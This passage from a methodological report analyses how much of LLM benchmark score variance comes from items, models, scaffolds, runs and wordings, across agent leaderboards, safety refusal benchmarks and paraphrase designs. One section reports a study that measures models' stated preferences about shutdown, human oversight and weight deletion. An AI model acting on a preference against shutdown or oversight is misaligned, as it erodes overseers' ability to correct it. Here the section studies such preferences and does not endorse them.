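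Repeat effects, which raise or lower a whole run's scores together, accounted for only 1.2% of the variance among strategies and 0.6% among models. Individual answers could still have changed considerably between runs, because those changes fall into the unexplained variance, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. Even if every answer varied independently, chance differences between run averages on a 50-item benchmark would produce apparent repeat effects about 2% as large as the unexplained variance. The reported effects are 5% and 2% as large, so there may be hardly any shift that affects a whole run.

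Even small variation between runs can change a ranking when two systems are close. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs. If run averages follow a normal distribution, averaging five runs of each would put the best strategy ahead about 95% of the time. That estimate applies only to the questions tested, and the rival could do better on others. Scores still varied between runs when the model was made to choose its most probable words.

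*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of voice agents, gives a clearer example of run-to-run variation outweighing item difficulty. It tested 12 systems on 213 customer-service and workplace scenarios, in which the agent talks to a simulated caller. It reports pass@k, which measures whether a system ever passes a scenario in $k$ trials, and pass^k, which measures whether it passes consistently. The two would be equal if every system always passed or always failed each scenario, but the median gap between them on the accuracy measure was 0.44.

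This gap limits how much of the variance scenarios can explain. With three trials and a success probability of $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

A gap of 0.44 then implies an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.15, which is the run-to-run variance of a single trial. The total variance of pass-or-fail results cannot exceed 0.25, so run-to-run variation would account for at least 59% of the variance in such a system's results, and differences between scenarios for at most 41%. If the same gap were measured over five trials per scenario, run-to-run variation would account for at least 39%.

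This counts against a general rule that items are the main source of variation in scores, but it does not rule out item dominance as defined here, because scenarios could still vary more than systems do. Some of the noise probably comes from the simulated caller, which has a new conversation each time. In a check of four systems, Bogavelli and colleagues had to regenerate 12% of the trials, almost always because the caller had not followed its instructions.

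### Tasks and models on agent leaderboards

*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy and colleagues, gives the most detailed breakdown of the variance. The study fits mixed models to right-or-wrong results from 22 agent benchmarks. Most of its 30,859 attempts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University. HAL covers nine benchmarks, 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The tasks include booking flights, reproducing the results of scientific papers, fixing software and finding information on the web. The remaining attempts come from 13 benchmarks in the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks. A base model run at two reasoning-effort settings counts as two models.

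The next table gives HAL's shares of variance on the log-odds scale. The first column averages over 54 frequentist fits that each left out one model. The second is calculated from the standard deviations in the main Bayesian fit.

| Source | Frequentist fits | Bayesian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within a benchmark | 33% | 30% |
| Benchmarks | 26% | 31% |
| Residual | 24% | 17% |
| Task-by-scaffold interaction | 5% | 5% |
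| Models | 3% | 3% |
| Scaffolds | 2% | 3% |
| Benchmark-by-model interaction | 2% | 1% |
| Task-by-model interaction | 0.4% | 4% |
| Other interactions with scaffolds | 5% | 5% |

In both analyses, the variance among tasks within a benchmark is about ten times the variance among models. Models' share of the variance stayed between 2.8% and 3.6% whichever model Hardy and colleagues left out, though this is only a modest test because these fits share nearly all their models.

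The task-by-model interaction's share of the variance is much less certain, and is ten times larger in the Bayesian fit. In a third method, based on distances between results, the interaction accounted for 40% to 57% of the variation within individual benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, partly because the method has no separate residual. The estimate depends heavily on each method's assumptions because there are so few repeated runs.

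Changing the scaffold had little consistent effect on overall success but a larger effect on which tasks a system solved. The task-by-scaffold variance exceeded the task-by-model variance with a probability of 84%.

### Ranking complete systems and ranking models

Each score on an agent benchmark is for a system, meaning a particular model running in a particular scaffold. Hardy and colleagues calculated relative reliability both for ranking these systems and for ranking the models inside them. The table lists the posterior medians for HAL and the size of each dataset.

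| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Scaffolds | Systems | Models, current tasks | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 18 | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 21 | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 17 | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
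| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 13 | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

In the same results, every benchmark ranks systems with a reliability of at least 0.935, while the reliability for models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. A company choosing a complete system wants to know which model and scaffold work well together, so it wants the measurement to include the model-by-scaffold interaction. That interaction is error when the claim is about the model itself, because another scaffold might favour a different model.

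The largest gain in the reliability for models from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. The model-by-scaffold interaction limits reliability here, just as a single judge's preferences did in the earlier derivation. Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, is the extreme case. Its 300 tasks already average out nearly all of the error that comes from tasks, so adding more would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

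More scaffolds would help, but the data are too limited to show how many an evaluator needs. If the ceiling of 0.153 for Online-Mind2Web refers to testing with one scaffold, the model-by-scaffold variance is about 5.5 times the model variance, and reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 17 scaffolds. For GAIA, a test of general assistance, it would take 7. However, Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings from two scaffolds agree, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. If task-related error is negligible, an evaluator would need roughly 750 scaffolds at the lower limit and 3 at the upper limit.

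Wide intervals are expected, because every benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Even CORE-Bench Hard, where the scaffolds agree best, has an interval of 0.631 to 0.947. There is good evidence that scaffolds can limit a ranking of models, but only weak evidence of how much they do so on any one benchmark.

The high value for SciCode, a test of scientific programming, is partly due to the log-odds scale. Every model tested on it scored below 10%, where log-odds stretch small differences in success rate. Hardy and colleagues found that reliability was higher on the log-odds scale than on the raw scale for benchmarks with many low scores, especially SciCode. The value of 0.811 is therefore not good evidence that SciCode's published percentages rank models reliably.

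Absolute reliability was lower on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero on the raw scale even as the number of tasks grew. A scaffold that helps every model raises all the scores, and adding tasks does not remove that shift. An agent's score is therefore poor evidence that the underlying model has passed a fixed capability threshold.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

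Agent leaderboards often combine benchmarks to rank models on agentic work in general. For that claim, a model's special strength on one benchmark is error, and adding tasks to the same benchmark does not reduce it. Suppose an evaluator divides $N$ tasks equally among $B$ benchmarks and runs each task with $S$ scaffolds. The error variance that affects the ranking of models is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mb} + \sigma^2_{mbs}/S}{B} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi} + \sigma^2_{e}/S}{N}$$

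The subscripts $m$, $s$, $b$ and $i$ stand for models, scaffolds, benchmarks and items, so $\sigma^2_{mb}$ is the variance of the benchmark-by-model interaction. The last term, which includes the residual $\sigma^2_e$, depends only on the total number of tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks therefore reduces the middle term without increasing the others.

The main Bayesian fit gives a model variance of 0.61 and a model-by-scaffold variance of 0.13. With one scaffold, the two components in the middle term add up to 0.57. The components in the last term add up to 4.06. The table shows the formula evaluated with these estimates.

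| Benchmarks | Total tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.46 |
| 9 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.82 |

With one benchmark, the middle term is 0.57 and the last term is 0.04. With nine, the middle term falls to 0.06. Hardy and colleagues' full calculation gives similar results, projecting an increase from about 0.44 to 0.75 for the same number of tasks. Once the tasks cover nine benchmarks, adding the second scaffold improves reliability more than adding another 100 tasks, given the same number of attempts.

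These projections are also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the model-by-scaffold interaction is 0.05 to 0.61. With the other estimates fixed, the reliability for nine benchmarks would be 0.85 at the low end of that interval and 0.56 at the high end, instead of 0.72. Spreading tasks across benchmarks helps whenever models have different strengths on different benchmarks, so the advantage is more certain than its exact size.

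Pooling can also save money. Running the full set of HAL evaluations costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. To see how much information this loses, they drew 500 random subsets of tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation with the complete results was 0.932, and the same model came first in 83% of the subsets. This test cannot reveal errors that the subsets share with the full data, such as those caused by the choice of scaffold.

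The benchmarks are not interchangeable, although the formula treats them as a random sample. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, lowered the pooled reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark. The remaining eight benchmarks no longer reached the signal-to-noise range that Hardy and colleagues targeted. CORE-Bench Hard has the most runs and separates models best, particularly with its own specialized scaffold. An evaluator who replaced it with another benchmark might lose much of the projected gain.

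Hardy and colleagues tested whether the pooled model estimates apply elsewhere by comparing them with results on four external agent benchmarks. They left out any HAL benchmark that overlapped with the external one. The average Kendall's τ was 0.789 for the pooled estimates and 0.463 for a simple average of benchmark scores. The pooled estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons included only six or seven models, and the fourth included 20. The 95% interval for each difference included zero.

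The Harbor data show the same benefit from covering more benchmarks. They include nine models and four scaffolds, but each benchmark in the analysis has only three to eight tasks. Estimated reliability fell when Hardy and colleagues restricted the analysis to benchmarks with at least four tasks, and fell further with a minimum of five. They suspect that task selection contributed to this, so Harbor is limited evidence for the size of the gain.

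Pooling benchmarks is useful only for claims about a range of tasks. For someone who wants an agent to book flights, a model's special strength on τ-bench Airline is what matters. Adding web browsing and competitive programming would make the ranking a more reliable measure of overall performance across those tasks, not of how well a model books flights.

### Selection and missing combinations

The variance estimates treat models, tasks and scaffolds as random samples, but none are. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so its 4,000 entries contain far fewer than 4,000 independent cases. Harbor has 82 tasks, chosen from more than 6,000 candidates after filtering for difficulty. A set of uniformly hard tasks can have less item variance than the wider range of work it represents. It can also make models look more alike, because most models fail most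 of the tasks.

HAL's scaffolds were also chosen to differ. HAL generally runs each benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold and one or two built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Models' relative scores may change more between two scaffolds chosen to be different than between two similar ones. If so, the reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841 underestimate the reliability across similar scaffolds.

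The data also contain 287 (25%) of the 1,134 possible combinations of HAL's 54 models and 21 benchmark-scaffold pairs. Only nine models appear on all nine benchmarks. These models and the few shared scaffolds let the analysis distinguish a strong model from an easy benchmark or a helpful scaffold.

A mixed model can handle some of these gaps. If a team runs its scaffold only with strong models, the analysis can use those models' results with other scaffolds to avoid attributing all of their success to the team's scaffold. It cannot correct for a team that tries several models and publishes only the pairing that worked unusually well. Without the unpublished failures, the analysis underestimates the interaction, which is how much the scaffold's benefit depends on the model. This bias would make the reported reliabilities too high, while the contrast between general and specialized scaffolds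 may make them too low. The published scores are not enough to determine which effect is larger. An evaluator could avoid the first bias by choosing the combinations in advance and publishing every result.

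## Evidence from safety and preference benchmarks

Capability leaderboards mainly rank models, while safety evaluations often have to support an absolute claim, such as a minimum refusal rate, so variation in item difficulty counts as error. Safety scores also tend to cluster near the safe end of the scale, which leaves little variance between models. Evaluators often write scenarios by hand, which limits the number of items.

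### Refusal rates and the mix of prompts

Suppose Model X refuses 99% of easy prompts, which ask openly for something harmful, and 80% of hard prompts, which disguise the request. Model Y refuses 97% of the easy prompts and 70% of the hard ones. Their overall refusal rates depend on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark contains.

| Mix of prompts | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 95.2% | 91.6% |
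| 50% easy, 50% hard | 89.5% | 83.5% |

Model X passes a 95% threshold with the first mix and fails it with the second, although its behaviour is the same. The ranking doesn't change, because Model X does better on both kinds of prompt.

Adding prompts in the same proportions would not resolve this. If an evaluator draws 200 prompts at random from a population in which 20% are hard, chance variation in the number of hard prompts moves Model X's expected rate by about 0.5 points (one standard deviation). Raising the hard share of the population to 50% moves it by 5.7 points. An evaluator who sets a threshold therefore needs to say which mix the threshold refers to, or set separate thresholds for easy and hard prompts.

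The number of prompts matters more when failures are rare. If a model passes all of 20 randomly sampled scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 scenarios with no failures. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyses six safety benchmarks. The smallest, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 prompts, so a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of 3%. Hand-written scenarios usually provide less assurance than these figures suggest, because one author's scenarios tend to resemble each other. Running the same scenarios again doesn't increase their number or variety.

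### Ranking models that are nearly all safe

The largest cluster of high scores in Spagliardi and colleagues' data is on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts. Of the 77 models tested, 67 gave safe responses to more than 95% of the prompts. Scores between 95% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 2.5 percentage points, so model variance among these 67 is small whatever the prompts are.

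A benchmark can still rank models reliably when their scores crowd near the top, if it has enough prompts. Suppose a group of models has an average score of 97% and a true standard deviation of one point. The relative reliability would be at least 0.77 with 1,000 prompts, but might be as low as 0.26 with 100. SimpleSafetyTests also has many scores near the top, and it may have too few prompts to rank models reliably.

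Spagliardi and colleagues fitted an item response model with a difficulty and a discrimination for each prompt. On its scale, the 67 models range from 1.19 to 6.06. A model with a raw score of 0.957 and one with 0.999 can be nearly five units apart. The raw scores already separate these two models clearly, since the first gave about 43 unsafe responses and the second gave one. The gap therefore doesn't show that the method recovers differences that the raw scores hide. Separating models that are close together would be a harder test.

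The paper does not report standard errors for the top models, but its formulas imply a lower limit. It estimates abilities with a standard-normal prior, which pulls them towards zero. The estimated ability satisfies

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j a_j\,(x_j - P_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the discrimination of prompt $j$, $x_j$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and $P_j$ is the predicted probability of a safe response. If every discrimination were 1, the right-hand side would be the number of unsafe responses predicted minus the number observed. A model at 6.06 with one unsafe response would then have about seven predicted ones. The difference of six comes entirely from the prior.

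The standard error of a model's latent score is $1/\sqrt{1 + \sum_j a_j^2 P_j(1-P_j)}$. With discriminations of 1, the sum cannot exceed the predicted number of unsafe responses, so the standard error is at least 0.35 at the top of the range and 0.15 at the bottom. For the gap between two neighbouring models, it is at least 0.50 at the top and 0.21 at the bottom. But the 67 models span 4.87 units, so neighbours are 0.07 apart on average. Even if all the discriminations were 2, the standard error of a gap would be at least 0.11. The latent scale can therefore divide the models into broad groups, but it cannot support a full ranking of all 67.

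Some models must also tie, because a score above 95% on 1,000 prompts allows at most 49 unsafe responses, which gives 67 models only 50 possible counts. When two models have the same count, the item response model can separate them only if the prompts they failed have different discriminations. A prompt's discrimination is uncertain when few models fail it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested these estimates by splitting its models into two halves. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of it in the other half on HarmBench and 28% on AdvBench, both sets of harmful requests. With priors that restrained extreme values, they kept 76% and 68%. Spagliardi and colleagues also used a prior on discrimination, so the second pair of figures is probably the better guide to their results.

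New prompts would help most with this problem, if they are hard enough that even safe models fail some. No model scored above 95% on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts about risks named in regulations and company policies. Adding models would only improve the estimates of how well each prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

Choosing informative prompts can reduce the number needed to rank models, but not on every benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six prompts chosen separately for each model produced rankings of ten held-out models that had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 questions, the same method had not reached a correlation of 0.90 with 3,000 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556.

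Prompts chosen in this way give a poor estimate of a model's refusal rate, because the method picks ones that the model might fail. A statistical model can convert the answers into an estimate of the full score, but this estimate is less precise than the ranking. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a fixed test of 25 items ordered held-out models by refusal strictness with a correlation of 0.94. Its estimates of their full scores were typically off by 4.7 points, which is too much to tell whether a model meets a 95% threshold.

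### Three factors across eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers eight benchmarks, 5,255 items and 192 models, with one response from each model to each item. The researchers removed 188 items that had no valid answers or on which all models got the same result. On many other items, nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails, so these items add little to a ranking.

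They still matter for an absolute claim because removing them changes the scores, so an evaluator who drops them to save money also has to adjust the threshold.

The researchers fitted an ability for each model on each benchmark and looked for factors common to these abilities. They used the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. These percentages don't measure how much of the variation in single scores comes from items, because fitting the abilities had already removed item difficulty.

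| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language-model judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity for TruthfulQA, a classifier for Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models' abilities on it had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the three benchmarks therefore cancels most of the difference between models. If each ability has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of only 0.21. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises this variance to 0.85, and a 25-item adaptive test then recovers the ranking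 with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. But the reversed average is not a better measure of safety, because it measures strictness and gives models credit for refusing harmless requests. Adding items of the same kinds would not remove this conflict. Reporting the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately is more useful.

The factors may also partly reflect how the benchmarks score responses. All four benchmarks in the strictness group use a language-model judge, and both in the contextual-harm group use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the response. A model that words its refusals unusually could lose points on both string-matched benchmarks for that reason alone. Shared scoring can't easily explain why OR-Bench-Hard scores move in the opposite direction from the rest of their group, but it could explain some of the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench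 and Health-ORSC. Rescoring all the responses with a common judge would test this without new items or models.

More models would help settle how many factors there are. In an analysis of individual items, one criterion favoured two factors, but predictions for held-out models kept improving with up to four, with much smaller gains after the second. The researchers consider at least two factors well established and the third less certain.

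Repeated runs show that the scoring method also affects the noise. When the researchers collected responses again from the same hosted models, a typical model's scores changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. If a model passes an item with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the run-to-run variance. The average variance is therefore 0.014 for Do-Not-Answer and 0.125 for TruthfulQA. Pass-or-fail scores have a variance of at most 0.25, so noise accounts for at least half of the variance in a typical model's TruthfulQA scores, even though the researchers had set the models to output their most probable words. For TruthfulQA, a steadier scoring method or several runs per item could help as much as more items.

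### A composite safety score with an uncertain reliability

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) treated benchmarks and scaffolds as the facets. It tested six models directly and with three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the answers.

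The four benchmarks were BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones), and a set of opinion questions that tests for sycophancy (tending to agree with the user). The main analysis covers 60,112 responses. Benchmarks accounted for 15.1% of the variance in single results, more than models (1.5%) or scaffolds (0.5%). Most of the variance, 77.6%, was within combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. This share includes differences in difficulty between prompts in the same benchmark, but the study doesn't estimate that item variance separately.

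The benchmark share is large mainly because the benchmarks' tasks are very different. With the direct connection, models resisted sycophancy in 33.8% of responses, while the average over all the benchmarks was 75.9%. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average, 89.6%, but has no valid sycophancy results because the service supplied a different Gemini model for those questions. Its average isn't comparable with the others because it leaves out that benchmark, just as Model X's refusal rate changed with the mix of prompts.

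Gringras estimated the relative reliability of a composite safety score over the four benchmarks and four configurations as 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimated standard deviation between models is 2.6 points, and the reliability implies an error standard deviation of 4.5 points. This calculation uses only five models because some of Gemini's results are missing. A method that can handle missing results used all six models and gave 0.37, with an interval from 0 to 0.89.

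An interval this wide is expected with only five models. Gringras calculated it by resampling the models with replacement, and a resample of five contains only 3.4 different models on average. A standard analysis-of-variance formula that treats benchmarks as the only source of error gives a similar interval, from 0 to 0.91. Given this result, the composite score could be useless for ranking models or could rank them well. This uncertainty is a good reason not to base a release decision on the composite, as Gringras concludes, but it is not evidence that the composite is unreliable.

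More models would narrow the interval without making the composite more reliable. If the estimate stayed at 0.251, the same formula would give an interval of roughly 0 to 0.5 with 50 models and 0.05 to 0.4 with 200. Raising the reliability requires more benchmarks, because the interaction between models and benchmarks makes up 58.8% of the random variance. Gringras projects a reliability of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Adding prompts to the existing benchmarks would hardly help, because each already has at least 500 and the sampling of prompts can account for no more than about 5% of the error variance.

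The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy questions, although that interval also starts at zero. On the sycophancy questions, the same scaffold can affect models in opposite ways. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often than with a direct connection, while Llama 4 Maverick resisted it 18.8 points more often. An average over scaffolds could hide changes of this size, so an evaluator who needs to know how safe a model is in a particular product should test it with that product's scaffold.

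The form of the questions can affect whether a model passes a threshold. In a smaller experiment, Gringras tested five models on multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 matched questions.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On BBQ, the average score across models would fail a 95% threshold with multiple-choice questions and pass it with open-ended ones. A program checked the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps between formats combine the effects of format and scoring. Adding questions would make the estimates of these gaps more precise but would not show which format to use. That depends on how people will use the model, and most products don't offer a list of answers.

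The main experiment also supports the concern about string matching. Replacing the language-model judge with a keyword classifier would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### Measured preferences and the prompts that elicit them

In preference studies, evaluators ask models to choose between outcomes or to say how much they would give up for one. The results have practical uses. Anthropic, for example, has committed to interviewing its models about their retirement and publishing the answers. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) tested whether such answers depend on how the evaluator asks.

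The study presented 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and free time, to eight models using five instruments, each a different prompt format. In one, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it predicts which it would choose. Two others record when the model stops taking points for an option as its downside grows, with the downside given in numbers in one and in words in the other. In the last, the model directly states an exchange rate between outcomes. Hung ran every combination five times.

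The variance analysis covers five models because the other three gave too many unusable answers. The object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how it orders the 15 outcomes.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Instrument-by-outcome interaction | 29.7% |
| Model-by-outcome interaction | 2.7% |
| Model-by-instrument-by-outcome interaction | 18.6% |
| Residual | 31.1% |

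The outcomes are the items here, and the 17.9% reflects an ordering that the models and instruments share rather than error. A stable preference specific to one model would appear in the model-by-outcome interaction, which accounts for only 2.7%. The three-way interaction, in which a model's ordering changes with the instrument, is seven times as large. Hung put the scores from each model and instrument on a common scale, which forces the overall effects of models and instruments to zero, so the analysis cannot show whether some models give higher ratings in general.

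The instruments differ in precision, which could make their results disagree even if the model's underlying preferences were the same. To allow for this, Hung simulated 200 studies in which every instrument measured the same profile. In the simulations, the three-way interaction made up 28% of the model-specific variance on average and never more than 44%, compared with 88% in the real data. Random error in the instruments is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

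The reliability of a model's profile is 0.051 with one instrument and one run, and 0.348 with five of each. Doubling the runs from five to ten would raise it only to 0.378, and the variance components imply that even unlimited runs could not raise it above 0.42. Doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. Adding outcomes would describe more of each model's preferences but would not make the existing part of the profile more reliable.

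Hung calculates that a reliability of 0.80 would require about 38 instruments, assuming that new instruments would differ from each other about as much as the present ones do. The present ones fall into groups. Averaged over the models, the results of the two instruments based on pairs of outcomes correlated at 0.99, and those of the two cost-based instruments at 0.86. Across groups, the forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical cost-based instrument and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Another variation on the forced choice would probably agree with the existing one and reveal little about whether either measures a stable preference. A behavioural task, which Hung designed but did not run, would be more useful.

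The negative correlation might also come from the wording of the verbal instrument. Hung had to write part of it because the original source covered only unfavourable outcomes, and acknowledges that the new wording might have reversed the scale. However, the numerical version also had almost no correlation with the forced choice, so the lack of agreement between groups does not depend on the verbal instrument alone.

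Reliability was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for accepting criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. The estimated variance between models was zero for weight deletion, memory across conversations, reduced computing power and the ability to leave a distressing interaction. Five models are too few to estimate these values precisely. The standard analysis-of-variance interval for human oversight runs from about 0.60 to 0.99, and an estimate of zero is compatible with a true reliability as high as 0.88. The zeros do not show that models have no stable preferences about weight deletion or memory.

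More models would improve these estimates, but only if the instruments work on them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a usable answer to only 63% of the prompts and refused 18%, and all its scored answers on the exchange-rate instrument were zero. Hermes 3 gave usable answers to 37%, often failing because it reached the response length limit. Hung proposes raising that limit and asking for an exchange rate within fixed bounds, which could bring the excluded models back into the analysis.

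## Using paraphrases to reduce item-specific noise

New items are expensive when experts write them or when each one is a detailed safety scenario, but a language model can reword an existing item almost for free. If some of a model's unexpected successes and failures depend on an item's phrasing, averaging over several phrasings should remove that part of the error. This requires a paraphrase set for each item, which is a group of wordings meant to preserve its content and correct answer.

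### Content and wording

Suppose a model that usually does well in physics fails a question about a pendulum. If it can't solve pendulum problems, it will probably fail every wording of the question. But if an unusual phrase caused the failure, it may succeed with another wording. The model-by-item interaction therefore has a content part that all paraphrases of an item share and a wording part that varies between them.

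With $n$ items, $k$ wordings of each and one run per wording, the error variance that affects rankings is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{content}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nk}$$

Only the wording and run terms shrink as $k$ grows. If the evaluator instead runs one wording $k$ times, the wording variance stays with the content:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{content}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nk}$$

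The invented benchmark used for the earlier decision studies has a model variance of 0.01 and a variance of 0.15 for the interaction and residual together. Suppose that the 0.15 consists of 0.04 for content, 0.03 for wording and 0.08 for run noise. (This gives the interaction a larger share than the earlier example of repeated runs did.)

| Design | Answers per model | Relative reliability | Standard error of the difference between two models |
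|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one answer each | 100 | 0.870 | 5.5 points |
| 100 items, five runs each | 500 | 0.921 | 4.1 points |
| 100 items, five wordings each | 500 | 0.942 | 3.5 points |
| 500 distinct items | 500 | 0.971 | 2.4 points |
| 100 items, unlimited wordings | Unlimited | 0.962 | 2.8 points |

Five wordings of each item do better than five runs of one wording because they average out the effects of wording as well as run-to-run noise. Distinct items do better still because they also average out content. The 100 items in five wordings are worth about 242 distinct items answered once, and adding more wordings cannot raise that above 375. If wording contributed nothing and content contributed 0.07, paraphrases would give the same 0.921 as reruns.

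Item difficulty splits into content and wording in the same way, because a clumsy wording can make an item harder for every model. Suppose that content accounts for 0.05 of the benchmark's 0.06 item variance and wording for the other 0.01. Using five wordings of each item then raises the absolute reliability from 0.83 to 0.90, while using 500 distinct items instead raises it to 0.96.

The best number of wordings depends on prices. If a new item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ to write and each wording costs $c_{\text{wording}}$ to produce, check and score, the most precise design for a fixed budget has

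$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{content}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{wording}}}}$$

With the invented variance components, an evaluator should use about seven wordings per item if an item costs 20 times as much as a wording, but only one or two if they cost the same.

### Grouping paraphrases in the analysis

A comparison of two models on 100 items in five wordings produces 500 differences. An analyst who treats them as 500 separate items will report a standard error of 2.4 points when the correct value is 3.5. The 95% interval will then contain the true difference only about 83% of the time, or 57% with 20 wordings per item. As the analyst adds paraphrases, the reported standard error approaches zero, but the correct standard error can't fall below 2.8 points. Miller's grouped analysis corrected the same mistake for DROP,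 where several questions share a passage.

The analyst can avoid the mistake by averaging within each item before computing a standard error. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) average the difference between two models over all prompt configurations for each item, then divide the standard deviation of these item averages by the square root of the number of items. The spread of the item averages already reflects both the content and wording variances, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate them separately.

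Averaging each item's paraphrase scores before averaging across items also gives every item the same weight. Otherwise, an item with eight usable paraphrases would count four times as much as an item with two, and content that is easy to rephrase would have more influence on the benchmark score.

Separate estimates are still useful for planning, because they show whether to add wordings or items. They require at least two wordings of each item and, to separate wording effects from run noise, at least two runs of some wordings.

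### How much wording matters

Early evidence came from rewording task instructions. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 20 language models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated most of the alternative instructions, and there were on average 240 usable wordings per task on LMENTRY (simple language tasks) and 175 on BIG-Bench Hard. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

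Model rankings also depended on how the instruction was worded. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every wording gives the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-Bench Hard. On 15 of these 25 tasks, they found two wordings whose rankings mostly disagreed. Each task had more than 10,000 pairs of wordings, so finding one such pair is not very surprising. They also scored each wording on only 100 items, so sampling noise explains some of the disagreement. The models in the main comparison are now several generations old.

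All the items in a task share its instruction, so using only one wording of the instruction limits reliability in the same way as using a single judge. An item's wording, however, affects only that item, so the formula divides $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$ by both $n$ and $k$.

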